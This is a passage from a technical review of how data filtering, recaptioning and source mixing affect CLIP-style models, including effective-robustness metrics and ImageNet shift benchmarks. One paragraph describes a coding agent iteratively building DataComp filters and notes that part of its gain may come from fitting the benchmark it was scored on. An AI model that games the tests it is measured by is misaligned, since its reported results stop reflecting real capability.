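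Filtering did more than select ImageNet's own pictures for training. Models trained on the data kept by DataComp's winning filter scored 4.2 points higher on average than models trained on the raw pool, and the tests included satellite images and tissue samples, which have nothing to do with ImageNet. Fine-tuning the Apple filter on ImageNet also improved results on all the altered versions of ImageNet tested, such as sketches, whereas adding ImageNet's photos directly to the training data did not help on several of them.

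The dependence on OpenAI turned out to be avoidable too. The Apple team trained a filter from scratch on Conceptual Captions, its 12-million-pair successor and 15 million pairs from Shutterstock, all publicly available. It matched OpenAI's model as a filter and was slightly ahead on ImageNet:

| Data behind the filter | ImageNet, pool of 128 million | ImageNet, pool of 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|
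| Public sets | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| OpenAI's private set | 28.5 | 57.8 |

That comparison stops at 1.28 billion pairs, and the best published filter still relies on private verified captions and on ImageNet. The public sets also depend on private judgement, since Google's classifier helped select the pairs in Conceptual Captions, and Ging and colleagues say its larger successor also relies on Google's image-recognition service. Every filter of this kind reflects some earlier decision about which pictures and captions belong together, and it discards some subjects and groups of people more often than others.

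### Rewriting captions instead of discarding pairs

*Recaptioning* keeps images that a filter would discard for their bad captions and has a model write new captions for them. Yokoo and colleagues generated a BLIP-2 caption for every image in DataComp's smallest pool, kept whichever of the old and new captions had the higher CLIP score, and then took the top-scoring half of the pairs. Compared with filtering alone, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 4.7% to 7.4% and the average score from 16.3% to 19.7%, a larger gain than any filter had given them at that pool size.

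Their final entry in the track that allows outside data reached 24.2%, but more than half of the further gain came from adding the training sets of eight benchmarks. Including MNIST's handwritten digits three times raised the score on MNIST from 43% to 75%.

Nguyen and colleagues studied recaptioning on DataComp in 2023. In a comparison by Liang and colleagues, Nguyen's method reached 59.8% on ImageNet from the pool of 1.28 billion pairs, below the 63.1% that DataComp's own filter reached with the same type of encoder. Liang and colleagues cite Nguyen's work for the warning that generated captions may make the data less varied. Lai and colleagues at Apple had suspected the same when training on merged captions alone lowered ImageNet accuracy.

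Recap-DataComp-1B is a far larger recaptioned dataset, made by rewriting the captions of DataComp-1B. A ViT-B/16 trained on it for about 2.7 billion samples reached 69.2%. Liang and colleagues reached 68.7% with half as many samples, using pairs that the Apple filter had selected and that kept their original captions. Careful selection seems to work at least as well as new captions for naming objects.

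The results are different for retrieval. HQ-CLIP, a 2025 system, was trained on detailed generated captions for images that had passed the Apple filter. The table compares it with a model that Liang and colleagues trained on filtered pairs without rewriting the captions. The retrieval columns give R@1 averaged over both search directions, and the last column gives results on a test of 290 categories that are rare in web data.

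| Captions | MS-COCO | Flickr30K | ImageNet | Rare categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | 44.3 | 68.1 | 68.7 | 42.4 |
| Detailed generated captions (HQ-CLIP) | 52.2 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 38.2 |

HQ-CLIP had more than twice as many samples and mostly larger images, so some of its lead in retrieval is due to extra training. Despite these advantages, it scored lower on rare categories. A captioning model that can't identify an unusual bird will write "a small brown bird on a branch", omitting the species name that was in the alt text.

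### Thirty million images against ten billion

Mohan, Souri and colleagues at Samsung (2026) used recaptioning extensively in *GoldiCLIP*. They trained on about 27 million images from three public sets, with six captions per image from three vision-language models, and added several training objectives. The table compares their model with SigLIP 2, which has an image encoder of the same size and was trained on 10 billion images.

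| Test | GoldiCLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, text to image, R@1 | 55.5 | 52.5 |
| MS-COCO, image to text, R@1 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 57.4 | 78.2 |
| Car models, zero-shot | 34.5 | 93.4 |
| Aircraft models, zero-shot | 6.6 | 54.8 |

GoldiCLIP, trained on over 300 times fewer images, was slightly better at matching pictures to sentences but far worse at naming things. Mohan and colleagues suggest it lagged at naming because thirty million images cover fewer concepts and because the generated captions are coarse and rarely include specific names, such as aircraft types. They conclude that richer supervision alone doesn't close this gap.

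Most of the retrieval result came from the captions. An ordinary SigLIP model trained on the same 30 million images reached 49.0% in text-to-image search, and the new objectives added the other 6.5 points. OpenAI's CLIP, with the same type of image encoder and 400 million web texts, reached 33.1%. The 30 million images do not include the data used to train the captioning models, and the captions draw on that training.

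Another weakness of generated captions is that models trained on them handle searches phrased as questions worse than searches that look like captions. Mohan and colleagues added a question-answering objective, and their model then ranked a correct image in the top two for 55.8% of questions, close to SigLIP 2's 57.0%. Other models trained on 30 million recaptioned images scored below 50%. Mohan and colleagues suspect that the size and messiness of web text protect billion-scale models from this kind of overfitting, which would be a benefit of noise.

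### Where the curves flatten

In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained an image encoder, GenLIP, at ByteDance to predict an image's caption word by word, without a contrastive loss. They used the billion pairs of Recap-DataComp-1B and compared versions trained on 1 to 8 billion samples. Scores rose steeply up to 4 billion samples and then flattened, with only minor gains in answering questions about pictures and writing captions.

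Going from 4 to 8 billion samples meant a fifth to eighth pass through the same billion pairs, so this curve doesn't show that 4 billion distinct pairs are enough. Goyal and colleagues found that their best data had lost its advantage by about that many passes. New pairs might have kept the curve rising.

Fang and colleagues report that GenLIP matches or beats SigLIP 2 with a fifth of the samples, 8 billion against 40 billion. They joined each encoder to a language model and averaged the scores over 14 tests of reading documents, answering questions and writing captions:

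| Encoder size | SigLIP 2 | GenLIP after 8 billion samples | GenLIP after the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 58.7 | 55.2 | 61.5 |
| Middle | 60.6 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| Largest | 61.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

After training on the 8 billion samples, GenLIP was behind at every size. It moved ahead only after a second stage, which used 39 million images, less than half a percent as many, at higher resolution and with long captions. Higher resolution helps with reading small print, so the captions can't account for all of the gain, but the result shows how much a small set of detailed examples can add to a large general one.

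### Selection in 2026

Heavy filtering is still normal. *Mage-Flow*, an image generator from July 2026, began with about 10 billion raw pairs from open datasets and kept 1.3 billion, a share close to that of DataComp's winning filter. *Mage-Flow* then added pairs for what web data covers poorly, including rare objects, unusual attributes and long passages of text within images.

*What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) reports that once a CLIP-score filter has removed the gross mismatches, raising the threshold no longer selects for captions that teach a model how objects, attributes and relations fit together. Its alternative replaces a phrase in the caption with a made-up word and measures how much the score changes. If replacing "on the left of the dog" doesn't change the score, the phrase was contributing little. On a set the size of Conceptual Captions, training on the half of the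 pairs that ranked highest on this measure beat training on the full set by 1.9 points on a test of relations between objects, and beat training on an equally large CLIP-score selection by 1.0 points.

Ging and colleagues built a dataset from image searches instead of filtering a crawl. They listed 135,000 things to look for from Wikidata and WordNet, used language models to combine them with attributes ("porous rock", "wolf in the snow"), and sent 416,000 queries to commercial image search engines. They collected 33 million images with 45 million alt texts for about $10,000 in search fees. On ImageNet, their model was comparable with models that had trained 20 times as long. The method resembles CLIP's query list, except that a search engine has already selected pictures to match each query. This selection replaces filtering by CLIP score and is no easier to inspect.

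Software agents can now search for a good filter themselves. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code the smallest DataComp task and let it write a filter, train on the result, read the scores and revise. Within ten rounds it clearly beat the baseline of keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. In the paper's main experiments, on data for teaching vision-language models to follow instructions, agents mostly adjusted settings such as the mix of sources, and they tried new kinds of selection only when required to adapt a published method. Since the agent receives the benchmark scores after each round, some of its gain may come from fitting the tests.

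The shared pool that made these comparisons clean is also shrinking, because DataComp distributes only links and the images stay on the websites that published them. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) used 11.49 million of the smallest pool's 12.8 million pairs because the other links no longer worked. Liang and colleagues recovered 130 million of 192 million candidates from a filtered part of the larger pool. Two teams that download the same pool at different times may therefore start with different images, and a small difference between their scores may not come from their filters.

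## Robustness to changed images and what causes it

A model can recognize a banana in an ordinary photograph but fail to recognize one in a pencil sketch. A *distribution shift* is a systematic difference like this between two sets of images. CLIP and ALIGN lost much less accuracy than earlier models when the images changed. Later experiments point mostly to the variety of the training images as the cause, although language was a natural explanation because both models had also learned from text.

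### Five changed versions of ImageNet

Most studies use some or all of five test sets built around ImageNet's classes:

| Test set | Images |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, patterns and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches |
| ObjectNet | Real objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and camera angles; 113 of its classes are also in ImageNet |
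| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs of 200 classes that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong |

Google reported ALIGN's zero-shot accuracy on three of them, next to CLIP's:

| Test set | ALIGN | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 92.2 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 75.8 | 77.2 |

Both models score higher on the artworks in ImageNet-R than on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. ImageNet-V2 allows a more direct comparison because it has the same classes and the same kind of pictures as ImageNet. Both models score about 6 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet.

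### Separating robustness from accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why accuracy on the changed images is a poor measure of robustness. One model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the changed one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the changed images, but its accuracy fell 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

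The size of the loss is a poor measure too, because more accurate models usually lose less. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. The *effective robustness* of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test, and β(x) is the changed-test accuracy expected of an ordinary model that scores x on the standard test.

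Suppose ordinary models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet get 63% on ImageNet-V2, and a CLIP-like model with the same ImageNet accuracy gets 69%. The CLIP-like model's effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report similar figures in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, where most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2 and OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

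To find β, researchers fit a curve to many ordinary models:

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b).

Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), expit is its inverse, and w and b are the fitted slope and offset. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to move, and on this stretched scale the models fall close to a straight line. For illustration, take a slope of 1 and an offset that turns 75% into 63%:

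| ImageNet accuracy | Expected on ImageNet-V2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 14 |
| 75 | 63 | 12 |
| 85 | 76 | 9 |

A model with 85% accuracy that loses 9 points has no effective robustness. For ALIGN, which starts at 76.4%, the same illustrative line would predict about 65% on the changed images, so its actual 70.1% would give it about 5 points of effective robustness.

A bad model can also have high effective robustness. If the ordinary model at 75% and 63% replaced half of its answers with random guesses, it would score about 37.5% and 31.5%. The illustrative line expects about 25% from a model at 37.5%, so the damaged model would have an effective robustness of about 6 points, the same as the CLIP-like one. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the changed images when a model is modified. Here it would be −31.5 points. Among real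 models, those trained to resist adversarial images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of near-identical video frames, but among ResNet-50s their relative robustness was −8.5 points.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. They fitted a line to 78 ordinary models to predict accuracy on changed images from accuracy on ImageNet. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and nearly as good for ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). Most of the 86 models designed or trained to be robust lay close to the same line. The exceptions were mainly models trained on far more data, and they gained little. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness, meaning accuracy above what the line predicts, was 2.1 points for a model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for one trained on a billion Instagram images, and −0.2 for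 a ResNet-101 trained on Google's 300 million JFT images.

They then trained models on a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/32 of ImageNet. Less data lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but the models stayed on the line relating the two accuracies. Training on only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes had the same effect. Fang and colleagues report that Miller and colleagues reached the same conclusion about random subsets in 2021.

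The pattern makes sense, because a random half of a dataset has the same mixture of pictures as the whole. If one picture in a thousand is a sketch before the cut, about one in a thousand is afterwards. A model trained on the half is worse at everything, including sketches, but its balance of skills hardly changes. Adding more pictures of the same mixture should move it back up the line.

Taori and colleagues note that their experiments can't rule out an effect that appears only with far larger datasets, because all their subsets were smaller than ImageNet.

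Accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't follow a single line as ImageNet accuracy rises. The dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. For stronger models, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Much of a gain like CLIP's, which scores 77.2%, can therefore come from being a better classifier than a ResNet-50. Several later studies leave ImageNet-A out for this reason.

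### Five possible causes

CLIP's effective robustness was much larger than anything in that collection of 204 models. OpenAI had already found that the design and size of CLIP's encoders made no difference to it. Fang and colleagues, a different team from the one that built GenLIP, considered five other explanations:

1. the number of training images
2. which images they are (the training distribution)
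3. the text that comes with the images in training
4. the text prompts at test time
5. the contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues dismissed the first based on the earlier experiments with random subsets, without running a new test. To test the third, they needed pictures with both class labels and natural text. No such set existed, so they made one. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo site Flickr, and an early release listed each picture's web address. They went through 14 million addresses, kept those that led to Flickr and belonged to the 1,000 standard classes, and collected the title, description and tags that the photographer had written. After matching the pictures to the standard training set and removing profanity, they had 463,622 images with text, which they named ImageNet-Captions.

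The texts are typical of the web. An image of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night", and one of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER". But the class name appears somewhere in the title, description or tags in 94% of cases.

Fang and colleagues trained one model on the pictures and texts using CLIP's method, and another with the same image encoder on the pictures and class labels. On most of the changed test sets, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models. Learning from text gave no extra robustness when the pictures were the same.

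These models were weak, with the best text version reaching only 31.5% on ImageNet, so a benefit that appears only in strong models could have been missed. Two further experiments make that less likely. In the first, the team started from OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million pairs. Accuracy rose but effective robustness didn't. In the second, they trained with CLIP's method on all of ImageNet, using captions of the form "A photo of a…" plus the class name. This model reached 76.6%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50, and was no more robust than an equivalent classifier. The second experiment is a strong test of the contrastive loss at high accuracy, though it tests natural text only weakly because its captions add nothing to the label.

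### Robustness with almost no language

The next experiment approached the question from the other side. Models trained with CLIP's method on YFCC-15M, the 15 million Flickr pairs that OpenAI had selected from YFCC100M, do have effective robustness. Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce it with almost no language:

1. They took an image encoder that had trained on the 15 million pictures alone. Its method, SimCLR, teaches a network that two altered copies of a picture belong together.
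2. They searched each title and description for the names of ImageNet classes. If a text named exactly one class, the picture got that label. If it named none or several, they dropped the picture.
3. They continued training the encoder as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures that had a label, about 11% of the set.

The labels were crude and uneven, with 280,351 pictures in one class and only one in another. The classifier still reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for CLIP's method on all the pairs, and averaged 18.8% against 19.9% on the changed test sets. Its effective robustness was similar to that of CLIP's method. Its training involved no language model and used text only for a word search.

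The team also tested more than a hundred variations of CLIP's prompts. They used OpenAI's templates, bare class names or random words around the class name, and varied the number of templates from 1 to 80. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses does. OpenAI had found a real gain from using each test set's own class names instead of pooling ImageNet's, which improved effective robustness by 5 points on average. Most of that gain came from a few test sets whose classes fit ImageNet's badly. In one, a classifier restricted to ImageNet's classes can detect a "person" only as a baseball player, a bridegroom or a scuba diver.

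Fang and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet's images with SimCLR and similar methods had little or no effective robustness, so contrasting images with one another is not enough to produce it either.

The study attributes the robustness to the training distribution, partly by eliminating other causes. The first elimination is the weakest, because the study did not train models on random subsets of a web-sized dataset. But there is also direct evidence, since models trained on YFCC were more robust than models trained on ImageNet whether or not they had learned from text. On this account, language matters indirectly, because using whatever text accompanies a picture lets a laboratory collect all kinds of pictures without labeling them.

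### The choice of standard test

Effective robustness depends on which test counts as standard, and using ImageNet favours models that never trained on it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* by making a second standard test from YFCC pictures, which they labelled by matching captions to class names. They plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against accuracy on each standard test. The models trained on YFCC looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard, while the models trained on ImageNet looked more robust when the YFCC test was.

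An invented example shows how the reversal happens. Two models both score 30% on ImageNet-V2. The model trained on ImageNet scores 40% on ImageNet and 32% on the YFCC test, while the model trained on YFCC scores 34% and 42%. Measured from their ImageNet scores, the YFCC model loses 4 points and the ImageNet model loses 10. Measured from their YFCC test scores, the YFCC model loses 12 points and the ImageNet model loses 2. Each model looks more robust when its drop is measured from the test that resembles the other model's training data, because its score on that test is lower to begin with.

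Shi and colleagues therefore predict accuracy on the changed images from both standard tests at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b),

where x and y are the two standard accuracies. The line becomes a plane. The table gives average effective robustness in points for models trained on YFCC and on 15 million LAION pairs.

| Changed test | YFCC, one standard test | YFCC, two | LAION, one standard test | LAION, two |
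|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.7 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.4 | 1.1 | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2.6 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

Nearly all the robustness advantage disappears when models are compared using two standard tests instead of one. A plane fitted to scores on both tests also predicts robustness scores much better than a line fitted to one. In the comparison with LAION, the line explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R scores and the plane explained 98%. The result was weaker for larger models not used in the fit. Publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION kept 7.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8.

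Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-style models aren't more robust than ordinary classifiers. They disagree with Fang and colleagues less than it seems, because both teams attribute the advantage of CLIP-style models to their training images. The teams differ over whether to call that advantage robustness once the measure accounts for those images. The LAION model is still the better choice for recognising sketches, but the result is bad news for anyone who hopes that CLIP's training method gives a model a general ability to handle unfamiliar images.

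The correction requires a test set that matches each model's training data. Outsiders can't make one for OpenAI's original CLIP or Google's ALIGN, so they can't tell how much of the 70.1% accuracy both models reach on ImageNet-V2 would count as robustness under this measure.

### Whether captions add anything

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (*Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, 2022) repeated the comparison between CLIP's method and ordinary classifiers on several web datasets. As in the YFCC experiment, they took class labels from words in the captions and dropped pictures whose captions matched no class. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP-style models on 15 million pairs from LAION and 12 million from Conceptual 12M, but always less robust on YFCC.

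The YFCC result appears to contradict the earlier finding of similar robustness. A likely reason is that the earlier classifier started from an encoder trained on all 15 million pictures, while these classifiers trained only on pictures whose captions named a class. Those pictures were less varied, which would explain the difference if robustness depends on variety.

Selection made a large difference within YFCC too. Feuer and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on about 2 million pairs chosen in two ways:

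| YFCC pairs | ImageNet | Average on changed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 11.9 | 5.4 |
| Caption names an ImageNet class | 16.7 | 10.8 |

Accuracy on the changed images doubled with the same loss and almost the same number of pairs. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the loss and the filtering method interact, and that trends found in weak models may not hold in strong ones. The first conclusion complicates the claim that the loss is irrelevant but supports the view that the choice of data is decisive. An earlier comparison of six web sources found that robustness varies by source.

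Web data contains far more pictures of some classes than of others. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely a model's accuracy on each class follows the number of training pictures of that class. A model is robust in this sense if it does nearly as well on rare classes as on common ones. Some researchers cite the paper as evidence that richer captions make CLIP more robust, but its test images are ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it does not measure robustness to changed images.

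By that measure, more descriptive text did help. When Wen and colleagues trained models on ImageNet-Captions with progressively more of the Flickr text, the models became more accurate and depended less on how common each class was. Part of the benefit did not come from language, though. A batch of 1,024 of these pairs contains only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so a rare class competes with fewer common ones at each step. An ordinary classifier became about as balanced as a CLIP model with simple template captions once it, too, was trained to choose among only a random subset of classes at each step.

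### Which kind of variety helps

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) investigated one feature of the training distribution that might matter for robustness, its mixture of visual styles. They cite earlier work in which CLIP's robustness fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models after researchers filtered its training data down to natural photographs.

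Kempf and colleagues built the mixtures by combining ordinary captioned pictures, such as those in ImageNet-Captions, and images from DomainNet, which shows the same classes as clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They kept the datasets at comparable sizes and tested every model on the same sketches. Only the last mixture in the table, which serves as an upper bound, included training sketches of the tested classes.

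| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures only | 19.5 |
| Ordinary pictures and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Adding clip art, paintings and two other styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, although the models had not trained on a sketch dataset. This is *domain generalisation*, the ability to handle a style absent from training. It was incomplete, since a model trained on sketches of the tested classes scored 14 points higher.

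The third row is surprising, because training on some sketches made the models slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of a limited group of classes, the model can learn that sketches always belong to that group, but the test uses sketches of other classes. Sketches of classes that are never among the possible answers don't teach this shortcut, and training on them raised accuracy to 36.9%. This is *compositional generalisation*, in which the model combines a class it learned from photographs with a style it learned from other classes.

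A model scored 50.7% on doodles of classes it had seen as doodles in training, but 1.7% on doodles of classes it had seen only in other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed doodles through partly separate internal features, so what it had learned about a class from other styles hardly helped it recognize doodles of that class.

These results plausibly explain ALIGN's 92.2% on ImageNet-R. Its filters did not remove drawings, and one of the six random samples that Google printed is captioned as a wallpaper design. The 1.8 billion pairs must include a lot of art, but only Google can count how much, or check how many of the tested classes appear in the data as paintings or patterns.

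One finding suggests that language does contribute something. Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. These improved as styles were added, but the CLIP models stayed ahead throughout. The team suggests that richer captions explain the gap, but it did not vary the captions to test this.

### Corruptions and adversarial images

The five test sets contain pictures that people made or took in the normal way. A *corruption* test damages existing pictures with noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy compression, and an *adversarial image* is one that somebody has altered on purpose to cause a mistake. Robustness to one kind of change does not reliably predict robustness to another. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, and of −0.05 for adversarial images. We therefore can't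 assume that the conclusion about training distribution applies to corrupted or adversarial images.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on altered pictures. They measured *attack success rate*, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. The changes included shifts in colour and contrast, two kinds of semi-transparent geometric pattern laid over the picture, added objects and standard corruptions. The average attack success rate also includes results on ImageNet-R.

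Taken alone, ten times more training data went with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and a model ten times larger with one 13.4 points lower. But large models usually have large datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they got

ASR = −0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters) + 137.67.

By this formula, ten times more data lowers the rate by less than half a point, so going from ImageNet's 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower it by only about 2 points.

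Most CLIP models did worse than their data size predicted, though a given CLIP design almost always did better with a larger dataset. The best model was DINOv2, which learns from pictures without text. Its largest version, trained on 142 million selected images, had a success rate of 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times more data came close. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to careful selection of the training images. That is possible, but DINOv2 also differs from CLIP in its training method, and no experiment changed the selection alone.

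None of these attacks used the model's own gradients to calculate the most damaging change to each pixel, as the classic adversarial attack does. A model that is robust to coloured patterns may still fail against that attack.

### What fine-tuning takes away

CLIP's robustness belongs to the zero-shot model, and further training on ImageNet removes much of it. OpenAI trained a new classifier on CLIP's frozen image vectors using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that OpenAI equated with about three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy on the changed images fell slightly:

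| Test set | Change after training on ImageNet's labels |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |

Among the tests with changed images, accuracy rose significantly only on ImageNet-V2, as expected of the set most like ImageNet. With a few labelled examples per class, CLIP was already less robust than the zero-shot version at the same ImageNet accuracy, and its robustness advantage kept shrinking as examples were added.

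Fine-tuning the whole model has a similar effect. With ImageNet as the only standard test, Shi and colleagues measured an average effective robustness of 6.0 points for their LAION models and −1.3 for models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The figure was 8.3 with WiSE-FT, which averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. ALIGN's 88.64% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that the fine-tuned model is robust, and ALIGN's scores on the changed test sets all come from the zero-shot version.

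### Architecture against data

Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLIMP* that a model's design can matter more for robustness than the size of its dataset. CLIMP replaces the transformers in CLIP with Mamba networks, which process an image or text in sequence and update a running memory instead of comparing every piece with every other. The team trained it on Conceptual 12M, which has 12 million image-text pairs. Two versions scored 49.8% and 48.1% on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a dataset 167 times larger, scored 42.3%.

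The claim about data rests on that one test. The comparisons with transformers trained on the same 12 million pairs are more informative:

| Test set | CLIMP (Mamba-2 text encoder) | Best transformer (RoPE-ViT) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.6 | 16.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.0 | 27.4 |
| ImageNet-O | 49.8 | 40.1 |

Without ImageNet-O, the two models average 31.6% and 31.5%. CLIMP leads by 2.6 points on ImageNet-V2 and by 2.8 points on ImageNet itself, so its ImageNet-V2 gain is about what the straight line predicts for a slightly more accurate model.

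The figure of 167 also understates what CLIMP learned from, because its image encoder had already trained on ImageNet and its text encoder was a language model with more than a billion parameters. Mamba may well be a better design for some purposes, such as processing high-resolution images, where CLIMP used much less memory. But CLIMP's robustness advantage was large on only one unusual test, and it was almost zero on the four changed test sets that the study shares with the earlier work.

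## Mixing web sources and overlap with the test sets

Much of the robustness of CLIP-style models seems to come from their training images, which vary across web sources. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six public sources separately and then on mixtures, to learn which sources make a model robust and whether a mixture keeps the strengths of each.

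### Six sources

| Source | Pairs | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr (YFCC) | 14.8 million | Photos with their owners' titles and descriptions |
| LAION | 15.5 million | Web images with alt text, filtered by CLIP score |
| Conceptual 12M | 9.6 million | Web images with alt text, more heavily cleaned |
| Reddit (RedCaps) | 11.9 million | Posts from 350 hand-picked forums, mostly photographs |
| Shutterstock | 15.5 million | Stock photos and illustrations with captions |
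| Wikipedia | 5.0 million | Article images with English captions |

All the models had a ResNet-50 image encoder. Nguyen and colleagues varied the amount of data and training to produce a range of models, from weak to strong, for each source. They then compared the sources by effective robustness, using ImageNet as the standard test.

No source was best under every distribution shift. All six gave the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Shutterstock was best on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual 12M and Shutterstock were far ahead of the other three on the artworks in ImageNet-R.

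The content of the sources may explain some of this. Several captions in a random sample from Shutterstock describe vector illustrations, including one of a hand-drawn eucalyptus plant. Shi and colleagues later showed that the choice of ImageNet as the standard test also matters, and the six sources probably differ in how closely they resemble it.

### Mixtures fall in between

Nguyen and colleagues then trained on 7.5 million Flickr pairs and 7.5 million LAION pairs. The resulting models' robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from each source alone. Training on all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the half-size mixture, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly between the two sources' lines. Training on a mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, gave less robustness on each test than training on the best single source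 for that test.

Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on Flickr and one on LAION, gave the same line as training one model on an equal mixture of the two sources. A laboratory considering a new source can therefore estimate how robust a model trained on the combined data would be without retraining on all of it, by training a model on the new source alone and averaging that model's outputs with those of its existing model.

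Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more from the better ones. That works if the laboratory knows what kind of image matters most. Otherwise, no source is best, and a mixture is a reasonable hedge.

The models were much smaller and weaker than CLIP or ALIGN. Nguyen and colleagues expect the pattern to hold at larger scale because earlier work found that models trained on as little as 1% of a dataset stay on the same line as models trained on all of it.

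### Why a mixture dilutes robustness

A simple mathematical model shows how this can happen. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and a list of d numbers

x = yθ + (‖θ‖/ρ) z.

- θ is a vector that points from one class towards the other, and ‖θ‖ is its length.
- z is random noise, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of the d numbers.
- ρ sets how strong the signal is relative to the noise. A larger ρ means easier data.

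Training averages y·x over all the examples. This gives θ plus noise, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. To label a new example, the classifier checks whether it points the same way as this average.

The two test sets have their own vectors, θ₁ and θ₂, and their own signal strengths, ρ₁ and ρ₂. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when d and the number of examples are both large, the accuracies on the two tests obey

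Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ [cos(θ₂, θ) ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) ρ₁)] · Φ⁻¹(acc₁).

θ is the vector of the training data, and cos(θ₁, θ) is the cosine of the angle between θ₁ and θ. The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The expression in square brackets is the slope of the line. A slope of 1 means the model does equally well on both tests, and a lower slope means it loses more accuracy on the changed test.

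The slope doesn't depend on the number of training examples. More data from the same source moves a model up the same line, as Taori and colleagues had found with random subsets of ImageNet.

Suppose both tests have the same ρ, the standard test points at 0°, and the changed test points at 60°. Source A also points at 0°, and source B points at 20°.

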